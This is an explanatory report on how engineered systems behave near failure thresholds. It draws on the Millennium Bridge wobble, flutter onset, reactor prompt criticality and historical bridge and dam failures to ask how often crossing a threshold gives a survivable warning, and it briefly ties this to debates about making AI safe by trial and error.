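In the test it took 166 people. Much of the gap may come from the damping ratio, which is hard to know. Belykh and colleagues use a figure for the same span that works out at about 2%, which would raise the answer to 195. The value of k is also an average from tests on several modes. Low and Burnton add that even after the crowd passed the critical number, the sway sometimes seemed to need a trigger, perhaps a gust of wind. The formula is therefore accurate enough for a designer to see that a span built for 700 people has a problem, but not for a steward to decide when to close the gate.

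It also helps explain why some spans swayed more often than others on opening day. The critical number is proportional to frequency, so fewer people are needed to set off slower modes, other things being equal. Ingenia reports that the south span, at 0.77 Hz, and the slowest mode of the centre span, at 0.49 Hz, swayed more often than the north span.

Adding damping is more efficient than adding stiffness. Doubling the damping doubles the critical number of pedestrians, but doubling the stiffness raises it by only about 41%, because frequency depends on the square root of stiffness. Arup calculated that a stiffening scheme would have had to make the bridge more than ten times as stiff.

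Arup could also design for the worst possible crowd. It chose enough damping for 2 people per square metre over the whole bridge. In its tests, people packed more tightly than about 1.8 per square metre had trouble walking and pushed less on the deck. The repair therefore put the threshold beyond any crowd that could fit on the bridge. This was possible because the condition that caused the problem has a natural maximum that the engineers could find.

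### What a crowd below the critical number shows

By Newland's calculation, half the critical number of walkers leaves half the damping. Above the critical number, the sway grows by a factor of about 2.7 in a time of

1 / [2π × f × ζ × (crowd / critical number − 1)] seconds.

For a mode at 1 Hz with 1% damping, the growth time with 20% more people than the critical number is 1 / (2π × 1 × 0.01 × 0.2), or about 80 seconds. With twice the critical number, it is about 16 seconds. A sway of 5 millimetres would grow to 75 millimetres in three to four minutes in the first case, and in about 43 seconds in the second.

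The same arithmetic shows how a small sway behaves in crowds of different sizes:

| Crowd, as a share of the critical number | Net damping | What happens to a small sway |
|---|---|---|
| Empty deck | 1% | Halves in 11 seconds |
| 50% | 0.5% | Halves in 22 seconds |
| 90% | 0.1% | Halves in 110 seconds |
| 120% | −0.2% | Doubles in 55 seconds |
| 200% | −1% | Doubles in 11 seconds |

People on the deck would have trouble telling the first two rows apart. At half the critical number, every sway still dies away, but more slowly, and few are large enough for anyone to notice how long they last. An engineer who shook the deck and timed the decay would find that half the damping had gone, but would first need to know that crowds can affect damping, which few bridge engineers did in June 2000.

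The size of the sway does not show how close the crowd is to the threshold either. Low and Burnton point out that doubling a sway quadruples both the energy that walkers put in and the energy that damping takes out. The balance between the two depends on the number of people, not the size of the sway. Someone who glances at a barely visible sway therefore cannot tell whether it is dying away or about to become a large one.

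A year of daily crossings by groups of 100 on the north span would therefore have given its owner almost no evidence about how it would behave under a crowd of 200. At the peak density that Ingenia gives for opening day, the north span would have held 420 to 490 people, about two and a half to three times the 166 who set off the swaying in the test. People in ordinary crowds don't all walk at the worst possible pace, so their threshold was probably higher than 166, but the opening-day crowd still exceeded it by a large margin.

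Limiting the number of people on a bridge can work once someone has measured the danger. Macdonald recorded the sway of the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol as crowds returned from a balloon festival, and the bridge's trust now closes it at the festival's peak times. In London, staff had to choose a limit on the first Sunday, before the measurements existed and with a crowd waiting to cross.

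### Survivable for whom?

For a bridge, it helps to ask about survival at five levels.

| Level | What survival means | Millennium Bridge | Tacoma Narrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | The people on the structure get off alive | Yes | Yes, though a dog died |
| Structure | Engineers can repair it and return it to use | Yes, after 20 months | No |
| Owner | The body responsible can still pay for a repair or a replacement | Yes | Yes, with a new bridge almost ten years later |
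| Profession | Other engineers can study the failure and change their designs | Yes | Yes |
| Society | People in general can carry on and change the rules | Yes | Yes |

At the level of the structure, survival means recoverability, and the two bridges differ only at this level. Tacoma is the standard example of a disaster, and the Millennium Bridge of a lucky escape, mostly because people judge them by what happened to the deck. Tacoma may have been more useful to the profession, since it changed how engineers design every long suspension bridge.

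Whether a system survives is a separate question from whether the people using it do. No people died when the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed. Hundreds died in the Cambodian stampede, on a bridge that stayed standing. In both cases, judging the outcome only by whether the bridge survived would lead to the wrong conclusion about the people.

Engineers can also fail to learn from an accident that everyone survives. At the press conference in June 2000, Fitzpatrick said that a Japanese footbridge had had a similar problem in 1989. According to Bridge Design & Engineering, the client was so embarrassed that it forbade the engineers to publish their findings. The users, the bridge and the owner all survived, but designers elsewhere learned nothing from it. Some accounts of swaying footbridges appeared in the technical literature before 2000, including a Japanese one in 1993. But according to Ingenia,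 none of them measured the force from the walkers, so a designer who read them still could not calculate how many people a new bridge could carry.

The problem in London could hardly be kept secret after 100,000 people had crossed the bridge and newspapers around the world had covered the wobble. Arup published its measurements the following year. Winslow, Oates and Weir (2014), who designed a footbridge at Chiswick Park, say the episode prompted significant research by structural engineers. Arup says its solution went into bridge design codes.

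The lesson spread unevenly, though. More than fifteen years after the wobble, *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* found that the American guide for pedestrian bridges still had no explicit rule accounting for how crowds behave together. A profession can learn from a survivable failure only if someone measures the right thing, publishes it and gets it into the rules that other designers follow.

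Both failures were survivable for society, because no failure of a single bridge could have stopped the people of Washington State or London from investigating it, paying for another one and rewriting the regulations. The two cases therefore give no evidence about failures large enough to take away that ability, the kind that most worries people who doubt that AI can be made safe by trial and error.

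## Gradual and sudden onset at a threshold

The sway of the Millennium Bridge levelled off at about 10 centimetres to either side. If every structure behaved like this just past its threshold, crossing the threshold for the first time would usually be a survivable warning. Vibrations can behave this way, but they can also jump from nothing to full size in one step.

### Two equations

In both of the equations below, r is the amplitude of a motion, such as how far a deck twists from level, and t is time. The control value μ (mu) stands for the condition that is changing, such as wind speed or crowd size. It is negative below the threshold, zero at the threshold and positive above it. Gradual onset follows

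dr/dt = μr − r³.

The left side is the rate at which the motion grows. While the motion is small, r³ is negligible compared with μr, so a disturbance dies away when μ is negative and grows when μ is positive. Growth stops when r³ has risen to equal μr, at r = √μ. The motion settles at 0.1 when μ = 0.01 and at 0.2 when μ = 0.04. If μ drops below zero again, the motion dies away.

The word "gradual" is a little misleading because the motion grows with the square root of μ. At μ = 0.01 the motion is already a tenth of what it would be at μ = 1. A part that breaks at r = 0.1 would therefore break almost as soon as the condition passed the threshold, so a gradual onset only helps a structure that can withstand larger motion.

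Sudden onset follows

dr/dt = μr + r³ − r⁵.

The r³ term now has the opposite sign, so a growing motion feeds itself until the r⁵ term stops it. Setting the growth to zero and dividing by r gives the possible steady motions:

r² = (1 ± √(1 + 4μ)) / 2.

With the plus sign, r = 1 at μ = 0, so the motion jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the condition passes the threshold. The motion then continues even if the condition drops back to just below the threshold, and stops only when μ falls below −0.25, where the square root no longer has a real value.

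With the minus sign, the formula gives the push needed to start the motion below the threshold. At μ = −0.1 this is about 0.34. Motion from a smaller push dies away, but a larger push sets off a motion of about 0.94, even though the system has never reached its threshold.

| Control value μ | Gradual onset: size of motion | Sudden onset: push needed to start it | Sudden onset: size once started |
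|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | No push can start it | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| −0.01 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | Any | 1.00 |
| 0.04 | 0.20 | Any | 1.02 |

"Sudden" refers to the jump in size as the condition changes, but the growth itself can start slowly. With sudden onset at μ = 0.01, a disturbance of 0.01 takes about 196 units of time to reach 0.1, then only 34 more to reach 0.5. Early growth is similar in both equations. Going from 0.01 to 0.05 takes about 150 units of time with sudden onset and 175 with gradual onset. Someone who sees a small motion growing can't easily tell whether it will stop at 0.1 or go on to 1, and could use up most of the lead time waiting to find out.

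### Safe, explosive and dangerous thresholds

Mathematicians call a threshold of this sort a bifurcation. Thompson, Stewart and Ueda (1994), in *Safe, explosive, and dangerous bifurcations in dissipative dynamical systems*, listed the types that a system typically meets when a single condition changes slowly. They covered systems that lose energy, as all real structures do, and sorted the types by whether the system's behaviour changes continuously or jumps. Thompson and Sieber (2011), in *Predicting climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation*, set out the three classes in terms that come down to this:

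| Class | As the condition passes the threshold | When the condition goes back |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | A new motion grows smoothly from nothing | The motion shrinks along the same path |
| Explosive | The motion abruptly becomes large, but its range still includes the old state | The old behaviour returns at the same threshold |
| Dangerous | The old state disappears or becomes unstable, and the system jumps to a different one | The system stays in the new state |

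The gradual equation describes a safe threshold, and the sudden equation describes a dangerous one. When a system crosses a dangerous threshold, small details can determine which new state it ends up in, so an engineer may know that a jump is coming without knowing where it will lead.

A slender column bows out gradually once the load on it is too great, and it breaks if it cannot bear the bending. A thin shell, like the skin of a rocket, can buckle suddenly under a load it seemed to be carrying well. Thompson and Sieber warn that "safe" is a technical term when applied to thresholds, and that a column can break at a "safe" threshold.

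Their list has 4 safe types, 6 explosive ones and 8 dangerous ones. They describe the fold, one of the dangerous types, as the most common in scientific applications. The counts alone are weak evidence of how often each type occurs, since one may be common and another rare. At a fold, the resting state disappears. The domed lid of a jam jar does something similar when a thumb presses on it. It gives slightly, then clicks into a different shape. If anything, the fold's reported prevalence counts against a general presumption that the first crossing will be mild.

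### Which kind occurs in bridges and aircraft

Flutter is a vibration that draws its energy from a steady flow of air. The standard linear theory, which assumes small motion, predicts that flutter grows without limit once the wind passes a critical speed. In wind-tunnel tests with larger motion, flutter often levels off.

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Investigation on the Nonlinear Coupled Flutter Motion*, mounted a 1.76-metre model of a deck section on springs, disturbed it at a series of wind speeds and measured how fast the motion died away. With the model level, the damping of the twist fell as the wind speed rose, and eventually became negative. Above that speed the model kept twisting back and forth with a steady amplitude, which rose smoothly with wind speed from zero to about 5.4 degrees, where the sensors reached their limit. This gradual onset, or "soft flutter",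 was the same whether the wind was rising or falling, and whatever the size of the first disturbance.

Many bridge decks seem to behave this way. *Experimental Investigations on the Nonlinear Torsional Flutter of a Bridge Deck* (2017) calls flutter of limited size typical of blunt decks, and of streamlined decks when the wind meets them at a large angle. But Gao and colleagues also review tests in which thin plates jumped straight to large motion and in which the outcome depended on the size of the initial push.

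Whether flutter sets in gradually or suddenly can depend as much on the angle of the wind as on the shape of the deck. For a proposed deck on China's Lingdingyang Bridge, a wind tilted by 1 degree produced soft flutter from 74 metres per second, below the 83.5 metres per second used to check the design. At other angles between −3 and 3 degrees, the flutter grew without limit but began only above the checking speed. The designers therefore had to weigh the mild flutter below that speed against the violent flutter above it.

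The Tacoma deck is still a disputed case. In cross-section, its roadway and solid girders formed an H about five times as wide as it was deep. In one set of tests that Gao and colleagues describe, twisting stayed limited for H-shapes less than 3.4 times as wide as deep and grew without limit for wider ones, which would include Tacoma's.

In *Wind-Induced Instability Mechanism of Old Tacoma Narrows Bridge from Aerodynamic Work Perspective* (2022), Hu and colleagues forced an H-shaped model to twist through large angles and measured the energy it took from the wind. The size at which the twist would level off rose with wind speed, as it does with gradual onset, and the damping mostly increased as the twist grew. Fuller and colleagues instead describe a twist whose damping became negative at large sizes. Engineers still disagree about the Tacoma Narrows failure despite extensive study, so they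 can hardly take the type of onset for granted in a new system.

Hu and colleagues may be right, but nobody at Tacoma recorded a gentle twist in a slightly weaker wind. One possible reason is that the threshold moved. If the ties at midspan restrained the twist until the cable band slipped, the wind may by then have been far above the critical speed for twisting, as later airflow simulations suggest. In the gradual equation, a large μ gives a large motion, so a system that is already far past the threshold when it becomes free to move goes through no mild stage.

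Aircraft show both kinds too. Thompson and Sieber give the flutter of fins and ailerons (hinged panels on wings) as an example of gradual onset. *Transonic Buffet Modeling via Invariant Manifolds* (2026) also reports gradual onset for buffet, an oscillation of the airflow, on a widely tested wing section. By contrast, Mair, Rezgui and Titurus (2018), in *Nonlinear stability analysis of whirl flutter in a rotor-nacelle system*, modelled a propeller on a mounting whose stiffness changes as it bends, and found that over a range of conditions the model could either stay still or whirl steadily, depending on how it was disturbed. *Nonlinear dynamic interactions between flow-induced galloping and shell-like buckling* (2014) finds the same pattern as the sudden equation in a model of galloping, in which a steady wind drives a blunt object from side to side.

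A small design change can switch onset from sudden to gradual. *Neural Differential Equations for Oscillatory Flows in Aeroelasticity Applied to Transonic Buffet* (2026) models a wing section with two modes of vibration. Onset is sudden when the frequency of one mode is 0.81 times that of the other, but gradual at 0.79, apparently because one mode absorbs energy from the other. When the absorbing mode is held still in the calculation, onset is no longer gradual. At least in this model, a repair that steadied a harmless vibration could therefore make a dangerous one start more suddenly.

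### Warnings that only instruments find

For small motions below the threshold, both equations reduce to dr/dt = μr. A disturbance halves in about 7 units of time at μ = −0.1 and in about 69 at μ = −0.01. An onlooker would miss this difference, as with a light crowd on the Millennium Bridge, but an engineer would detect it by tapping the system and timing the decay.

If nobody can tap the system, its ordinary jitter may be enough. The usual method takes readings at regular intervals Δt and fits the rule

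next reading = c × this reading + a random disturbance,

where c = e^(−κΔt) and κ (kappa) is the rate at which disturbances decay. As κ falls towards zero, c rises towards 1, and each reading looks more like the last. With readings one unit of time apart, a fall in κ from 0.1 to 0.01 takes c from about 0.90 to 0.99. The variance of the jitter grows tenfold over the same change, but its typical size only about triples. A deck that normally trembles by 1 millimetre would tremble by 3, which a sensor would pick up and a pedestrian probably wouldn't.

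The decay rate drops to zero at 12 of the 18 types of threshold that Thompson and Sieber list, so a falling decay rate is a fairly general warning. But it drops in the same way whether the onset is gradual or sudden. Instruments can therefore show that a threshold is near without showing whether crossing it would be mild.

Engineers also have to measure the right mode. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, the damping of the deck's up-and-down motion rose steadily with the wind while the damping of its twist fell to zero. An engineer measuring only the vertical motion would have thought the deck was getting safer. Measurements of the right mode can also mislead at first. *Nonlinear Dynamics, Volume 1* includes a wind-tunnel test of a model wing whose pitching damping initially increased with airspeed, then fell to zero as flutter began. Anyone who extended the early trend would have predicted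 that the damping would keep rising.

Climate scientists have tried the method on records of real abrupt changes. Thompson and Sieber describe a study by Dakos and others of eight ancient climate shifts, including the end of the last ice age. In all eight records, the climate recovered more slowly from disturbances before the shift. This is encouraging, but all eight records were already known to end in a shift, so the study could not show how often the same signal appears without a shift following. In *Nonlinear softening as a predictive precursor to climate tipping*, Sieber and Thompson (2011) also examined the end of the last ice age. They found no convincing fall in the rate at which disturbances decayed, although they did find signs that the climate had become easier to push in one direction.

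It is also hard to tell whether an alarm was false. Sieber and Thompson point out that a system can approach a dangerous threshold and then move away again. The decay rate would fall and then recover, and people might conclude that the warning had been wrong, even though a moderate disturbance when the system was closest to the threshold could have tipped it over.

Turbulence may make a hidden warning of flutter visible. In the computer model of *P-Bifurcations in Stochastic Flutter Model Under Turbulence* (2025), realistic turbulence set off intermittent bursts of oscillation at airspeeds too low for sustained flutter. A pilot might feel those bursts. If the onset is sudden, though, a gust that reveals the weakness may also be strong enough to start sustained flutter.

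### When instruments find nothing

With sudden onset, the push needed to start the motion shrinks as the threshold approaches, from 0.53 at μ = −0.2 to 0.10 at μ = −0.01. Sieber and Thompson explain that if the condition rises slowly enough, random disturbances will tip the system before it reaches the threshold. If the condition rises quickly, it may reach the threshold before a large enough disturbance arrives. Slow change therefore gives engineers more time to take measurements, but it also allows more time for a disturbance to tip the system early.

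A large shock can tip a system whose condition isn't changing. In the sudden equation at μ = −0.2, a push of 0.6 is enough. The decay rate stays constant until that push arrives, so an engineer looking for a trend will not find one. The only protection is to know how large a push the system can take and how large a push it might receive, and measuring how small disturbances decay doesn't reveal either.

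A system can also fail without warning when conditions change quickly. A marble stays in a saucer if someone carries the saucer slowly across a room, but rolls out if they jerk it sideways. The saucer's shape never changes, so tapping the marble beforehand would have shown nothing wrong.

Suppose a system returns towards its resting point at a rate of 0.1 per day and fails if it gets more than 5 units away. If the resting point moves by 0.2 units a day, the system settles into trailing it by 0.2/0.1 = 2 units and survives. If the resting point moves by 0.6 units a day, the gap grows towards 6 units, and the system fails when the gap passes 5. Small disturbances die away at the same rate of 0.1 per day in both cases.

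*Tipping points in open systems* (2011) treats shocks and rapid change as separate causes of abrupt failure, and stresses that neither requires any change in stability. In some cases of rapid change, the speed itself has a threshold that similar methods might detect, but only if someone measures the speed as well as the condition.

Even at an ordinary threshold, the usual methods work only if the condition changes much more slowly than the system recovers. Thompson and Sieber (2010), in *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation*, note that this stops being true very close to the threshold, because the recovery rate approaches zero. The measurements are therefore least reliable just before the threshold, when people most need them.

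### A narrow margin in a nuclear reactor

A small minority of the neutrons in a nuclear reactor determines whether operators have minutes or a fraction of a second to respond. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. A reactor is critical when each generation of neutrons is as large as the one before. Physicists describe any surplus by the reactivity, ρ (rho). A reactivity of 0.001 means that 1,000 neutrons lead to about 1,001 in the next generation.

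Most of these neutrons are prompt, meaning they come out at the moment of splitting. A few are delayed, because they come from fragments that take time to decay. nuceng.ca's *Supplement to Chapter 8 of Reactor Theory Fundamentals* (2004) gives a prompt lifetime of about 0.001 seconds. In fresh fuel, 0.7% of the neutrons are delayed, and they arrive about 12.5 seconds later on average. That raises the average time between generations to 0.993 × 0.001 + 0.007 × 12.5, or about 0.09 seconds, which is roughly 90 times the prompt lifetime.

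This helps only while the chain reaction cannot grow without the delayed neutrons. Once the reactivity reaches 0.007, the prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction, and the reactor is prompt critical.

DOE's *Reactor Kinetics Summary* (1993), from the United States Department of Energy, defines the reactor period as the time in which power grows by a factor of e, about 2.72. If all the delayed neutrons share one average decay rate, the period T satisfies

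ρ = ℓ/T + β/(1 + λT),

where

- ℓ is the prompt lifetime, 0.001 seconds;
- β (beta) is the delayed fraction, 0.007;
- λ (lambda) is the decay rate of the fragments that release delayed neutrons, 0.08 per second.

For a constant reactivity, once the initial jump in power has passed, these constants give:

| Reactivity ρ | Share of the margin to prompt criticality | Reactor period | Time for power to double |
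|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 7% | 165 seconds | 114 seconds |
| 0.001 | 14% | 76 seconds | 53 seconds |
| 0.0035 | 50% | 13 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 0.006 | 86% | 3 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 0.007 | 100% | 1.4 seconds | 1 second |
| 0.010 | 143% | 0.3 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

If an operator hesitates for ten seconds at a reactivity of 0.001, the power rises by about 14%. At 0.010, ten seconds of sustained growth would multiply the power by tens of trillions, but part of the reactor would melt or blow apart long before then. As with the crowds in London, growth is faster further past the threshold, but in a reactor its timescale shrinks from minutes to a fraction of a second within a surplus of ten neutrons per thousand.

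A training text from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives an example without delayed neutrons, in which power rises by a factor of 2 × 10⁸⁶ in one second. It also notes an exception to the rule against prompt criticality. Operators of TRIGA research reactors deliberately make them prompt critical in short pulses, which their fuel is designed to withstand. Good design can let one system survive crossing a threshold that would wreck another.

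The margin of 0.007 is a property of uranium that physicists had to measure. If the delayed fraction were ten times smaller, a reactivity of 0.001 would already be past prompt criticality, and the period would be about 2.4 seconds instead of 76. The designers of the first reactors could not have used a general principle about thresholds to predict which case to expect.

The same is true of bridges and aircraft. Anyone counting on a mild first crossing has to establish whether onset is gradual or sudden in that particular system, in the mode that could destroy it. Gao and colleagues could do this by raising and lowering the wind and disturbing their model by different amounts, because a violent result would have destroyed only a model. On a full-size bridge with sudden onset, the same test could bring down the deck.

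## How often failing structures give a warning

Engineers who cannot safely test whether a full-size structure would fail suddenly can study how similar structures have failed. No dataset gives the share of failing structures that showed a usable warning sign. Dam records come closest, because they include dangerous leaks that people stopped as well as dams that failed. In the broadest set of these records, about three-quarters of the serious cases ended without a failure. Bridge records are less encouraging, because about half of recent American bridge failures came during floods, which often leave no visible sign in the bridge itself.

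### What the bridge counts record

*Analysis of Recent Bridge Failures in the United States* (Wardhana and Hadipriono, 2003) covers 503 failures between 1989 and 2000. Floods and scour, the erosion of the riverbed around a bridge's foundations, caused almost 53% of them. Overloading and impacts from trucks, ships and trains caused another 20%. Other common causes were faults in design, construction, materials and maintenance. The failed bridges were 52.5 years old on average, so decades of good service did not guarantee that a bridge was safe.

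The cause of a failure is only indirect evidence of whether the structure gave a warning. If a barge hits a sound bridge, nothing in the bridge's earlier behaviour could have revealed the danger. Floods are harder to classify, because forecasters can often predict them but muddy water hides the hole growing around a pier. *Review of Hydraulic Bridge Failures* attributes around half of the failures in its database to water and concludes that these failures generally come without early warning. An owner can still close a bridge when the river passes a set level, but has to work out that level in advance, because the bridge may look normal until it moves.

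A second problem is the broad definition of failure. KPBS's *Study Answers Question of Why Bridges Collapse* (2007) reports that it covered anything from a collapse to damage so serious that the bridge had to close. A bridge that is closed in time because an inspector found a dangerous crack seems to count as a failure, just as a bridge that falls with traffic on it does. The total therefore includes both cases where a warning worked and cases where there was no warning.

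Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* reports 76 deaths and 161 injuries from the 503 failures. Even if every death came from a different failure, 427 of the failures, or 85%, killed nobody. That does not mean the users had a warning, since a bridge can wash away without notice at night when no one is on it.

Other collections are even less help. Bridgeforum's *Bridge Collapse Database* covers 360 collapses around the world, but mainly gives brief descriptions and statistics such as the location and number of deaths.

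*Observations and Trends among Collapsed Bridges in New York State* (2017) offers more direct evidence because it uses the last inspection before each collapse. Inspectors had rated 45 of the collapsed bridges, or 46%, as structurally deficient, which usually means that a main part of the bridge is in poor condition. But the study estimates that only about 1 in 1,200 structurally deficient bridges collapses in a year. At that rate, a structurally deficient bridge has less than a 2% chance of collapsing within 20 years.

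The rating is a useful warning only if deficient bridges collapse more often than others. In 2009 the Federal Highway Administration rated 12% of American bridges as structurally deficient. If New York's share was about the same, its deficient bridges collapsed roughly six times as often as its other bridges. The rating was a real but weak warning, and more than half of the bridges that collapsed had not been rated deficient.

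### Dams, where engineers count the near misses

Water seeping through or under an earth dam can carry soil away and leave a channel that grows until the dam breaches. Engineers call this internal erosion. Robbins and Griffiths (2018) report that it accounts for 46% of historical failures of embankment dams, which are made of earth or rock.

The Bureau of Reclamation, a United States agency that owns many large dams, uses an international definition to separate failures from accidents in its manual *Internal Erosion Risks for Embankments and Foundations* (2019). A failure leaves the dam unable to hold back water, while an accident is an event that people prevented from becoming a failure. The manual gives worldwide counts of both for large dams built between 1800 and 1986, excluding China and early Japanese dams. The shares in this table are calculated from those counts.

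| When it happened | Through the embankment: failures / accidents | Share stopped | Through the foundation: failures / accidents | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First filling of the reservoir | 24 / 26 | 52% | 4 / 23 | 85% |
| Rest of the first five years | 7 / 13 | 65% | 10 / 19 | 66% |
| After five years | 18 / 60 | 77% | 5 / 36 | 88% |
| All cases, including other or unknown dates | 51 / 102 | 67% | 21 / 85 | 80% |

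Across both columns, people stopped 187 of 259 cases, or 72%. More recent American figures are similar. *Understanding Dam Failures*, from the Association of State Dam Safety Officials, lists 173 dam failures that state programmes reported between January 2005 and June 2013, and 587 incidents that would probably have become failures if nobody had intervened. People therefore stopped 77% of these cases.

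Erosion through the embankment was hardest to stop during the first filling, when the dam holds back its full load of water for the first time. People caught only about half of those cases. This pattern does not hold for erosion through the foundation, so it is not a general rule about first use, but it is still a reason not to assume that a structure's first serious test will be gentle.

The Bureau of Reclamation's record on its own dams is much better. It knows of 97 incidents at 60 dams, which are about a quarter of its embankments. Only one incident, or about 1%, led to a breach, at Teton Dam in Idaho in 1976. In 31 of the 97 cases there was heavy seepage but no clear evidence of moving soil, so some may never have been dangerous. Without those 31, the rate is one breach in 66 incidents, which is still under 2%.

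Inspection may explain much of the difference between 77% and 99%. The state figures include many small dams with few visitors, whereas the Bureau counts dams whose failure would do serious harm and has staff to watch them. The manual says that people, including some members of the public, usually found the trouble by seeing a sinkhole, muddy water or a small fountain of sand. Routine instrument readings revealed few of the cases. Sometimes the soil collapsed into the channel and plugged it, which gave people more time or a visible sign of trouble.

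These percentages don't measure how many failing dams gave a warning. The share stopped is inflated by leaks that count as accidents but would never have destroyed the dam, though owners may also fix leaks without reporting them, which would lower it. Some of the failures had visible signs that people saw too late, so more dams had a sign than were saved. Three-quarters is a fair guess only for how often people stop internal erosion once it becomes serious enough to record.

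The counts also leave out erosion that stops by itself without anyone noticing. Robbins and Griffiths describe internal erosion as often completely undetectable. According to the Bureau's manual, many incidents went on for decades before anyone recognised them. A high success rate after detection is therefore weak evidence of how long the danger had already existed.

The time from the first sight of a concentrated leak to a breach varies widely, according to a table in the manual based on case histories. If the soil erodes quickly but is firm enough to form a roof over the leak's channel, and nothing upstream limits the flow, the dam may breach in less than three hours. More resistant soil can extend this to days, and some combinations of conditions allow weeks, months or even years. Someone who sees muddy water at the foot of the dam can't tell how much time is left without knowing what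 the dam is made of. Three hours may be enough to evacuate the valley, but it is rarely enough to drain a large reservoir.

### Deadly failures give a much darker picture

*A Procedure for Estimating Loss of Life Caused by Dam Failure* (Graham, 1999) lists 23 fatal American dam failure events from 1960 to 1998. The warning time was zero in 15 of the 18 events for which it is known, although Graham marks one of these 15 as doubtful. In the other three, it was an hour or slightly more.

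83% of the deadly failures came without a warning, while state officials report that people stopped 77% of dangerous incidents. Both figures can be right, because Graham's table includes only failures that killed people, and timely warnings let people get out of the way. He also reports that more than 400 American dams failed between late 1985 and late 1994, and that over 98% of those failures killed nobody. Many of the dams were small, but a reader who learned about dams only from the deadly failures would miss nearly every case in which a warning could have worked.

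Graham also defines a warning more narrowly than this report does. He measures the time between the first public alert and the failure, so a dam can have a warning time of zero even if somebody saw a leak but did not report it. Some of those dams may have given a visible warning that never reached the people downstream.

An alert can greatly increase the number of people who survive. At Teton, officials began warning people 75 minutes before the dam failed around noon, and 11 of the 25,000 people at risk died. Laurel Run Dam in Pennsylvania failed at night in 1977 with no alert, and 40 of the 150 people at risk died. The two failures aren't fully comparable, because people near a dam face a more violent flood than people many miles away. But Graham thinks the Teton failure would have killed hundreds if it had happened at three in the morning.

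In his guidance for estimating warning times, the timing of an alert depends heavily on whether people can see the dam, even for the same leak. For an earth dam that fails from internal erosion by day, he assumes an alert one hour before the failure if many people can see the dam. If nobody can, he assumes the alert comes 15 minutes after the flood has reached a populated area.

Graham finds that officials frequently issue warnings before earth dams fail, but not before concrete dams fail, though he bases this on few cases. The concrete St. Francis Dam in California failed around midnight in March 1928, when it was two years old. About 420 people died, and efforts to warn and evacuate others did not begin until a few hours after the failure.

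For buildings, the evidence is mostly individual cases. *Listening to the Structure* (2022) argues that structures often give warnings of collapse, and cites three bridges and the roof of the Hartford Civic Center, which fell in 1978. In each case, clear signs of failure appeared some time before the failure itself. The examples show that such warnings occur in very different structures, but not how often, because they were chosen for having warnings.

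### Failures without a usable sign

The Dee Bridge in Britain carried trains on cast-iron girders, which can break after bending very little. The government inspector disliked the design but passed the bridge in 1846, apparently because so many similar bridges seemed to be working. It collapsed suddenly the next year, just after workmen had added gravel to its roadbed (Henry Petroski, American Scientist, 2004).

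The Silver Bridge between West Virginia and Ohio hung from chains of steel bars, with only two bars in each link. In December 1967 one bar broke at a crack about a tenth of an inch deep. The other bar could not hold the chain together, and the whole bridge came down, killing 46 people. The crack was inside a joint, so an inspector could not have seen it without taking the joint apart.

The Lockheed Electra was a four-engined propeller airliner. Two Electras lost a wing in flight, one over Texas in September 1959 and the other over Indiana in March 1960, and all 97 people on board died. Investigators traced both losses to whirl flutter, in which a propeller and its engine wobble like a spinning top. An undamaged engine mounting kept the wobble under control, but a weakened one could let it grow until it broke the wing.

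In the two Lockheed Electra crashes, any sign of failure came far too late to save the crew and passengers, all of whom died. The first crash gave Lockheed less than six months' warning of the second, but investigators did not yet understand it. After the second crash, regulators limited the Electra's speed while Lockheed strengthened the engine mountings and wings, so engineers were able to correct the design and keep the aircraft in use.

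A design can look risky even when the structure shows no symptoms. Petroski draws on a thesis by Paul Sibly, who studied failures when engineers extended a familiar type of bridge beyond past experience. The Dee Bridge was the longest of its type, at almost 100 feet. But the Tay Bridge in Scotland, which fell in a storm in 1879 with a train on it, had no record-breaking span, so a rule that flagged only those would have missed it.

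### Structures that moved and survived

Many structures have moved alarmingly and are still in use. These are four of the clearest cases.

| Structure | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge, San Francisco, 1951 | The deck moved so much in gusts of 69 miles per hour that officials closed the bridge for a few hours | By 1954 engineers had added bracing under the deck that made it stiffer against twisting |
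| Volgograd Bridge, Russia, 2010 | The deck rose and fell in waves seven months after the bridge opened | Officials closed it for several days, and engineers later installed dampers |
| Humen Bridge, China, 2020 | The deck rose and fell while temporary barriers stood along its edges | Workers removed the barriers, and the bridge reopened after ten days |
| SEG Plaza, Shenzhen, China, 2021 | A tower about 350 metres tall shook, and people fled into the street | Workers removed the masts on the roof, and the building reopened within four months |

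Three of these four cases probably don't count as averted disasters. Engineers blamed the motion at Volgograd, Humen and SEG Plaza on resonance with eddies that break away from alternate sides of a blunt object in the wind, and this kind of motion usually levels off. People were right to close all three for inspection, but the motion might never have caused a collapse.

The Golden Gate Bridge is the best example of a useful warning, because its new bracing dealt with twisting, the motion that had destroyed the Tacoma deck. Even so, nobody can show that the bridge would have fallen without the bracing, and it had already stood for 14 years. It also survived in 1987, when its deck swayed sideways under a huge crowd that had walked onto it for its fiftieth anniversary.

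Petroski reports that, the year before the Millennium Bridge swayed, the Solferino footbridge in Paris swayed by 2 centimetres on its opening day, and officials closed it that day. Engineers had already tested it with 150 people dancing to a beat chosen to reveal such problems, but the test did not reveal the sideways motion that an ordinary crowd soon produced.

### False alarms and weak warnings

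The Deer Isle Bridge in Maine, which opened in 1939, and the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge both moved in the wind but stayed up, so visible motion alone did not predict collapse. Petroski adds that several suspension bridges of the 1930s moved unexpectedly. Engineers added cables to them but couldn't agree where the cables should go because they did not fully understand the motion.

It is hard to tell whether the motion of the Bronx-Whitestone and Deer Isle bridges was a true warning or a false alarm, because engineers stiffened both. The bridges would still be standing whether the stiffening prevented a collapse or was unnecessary.

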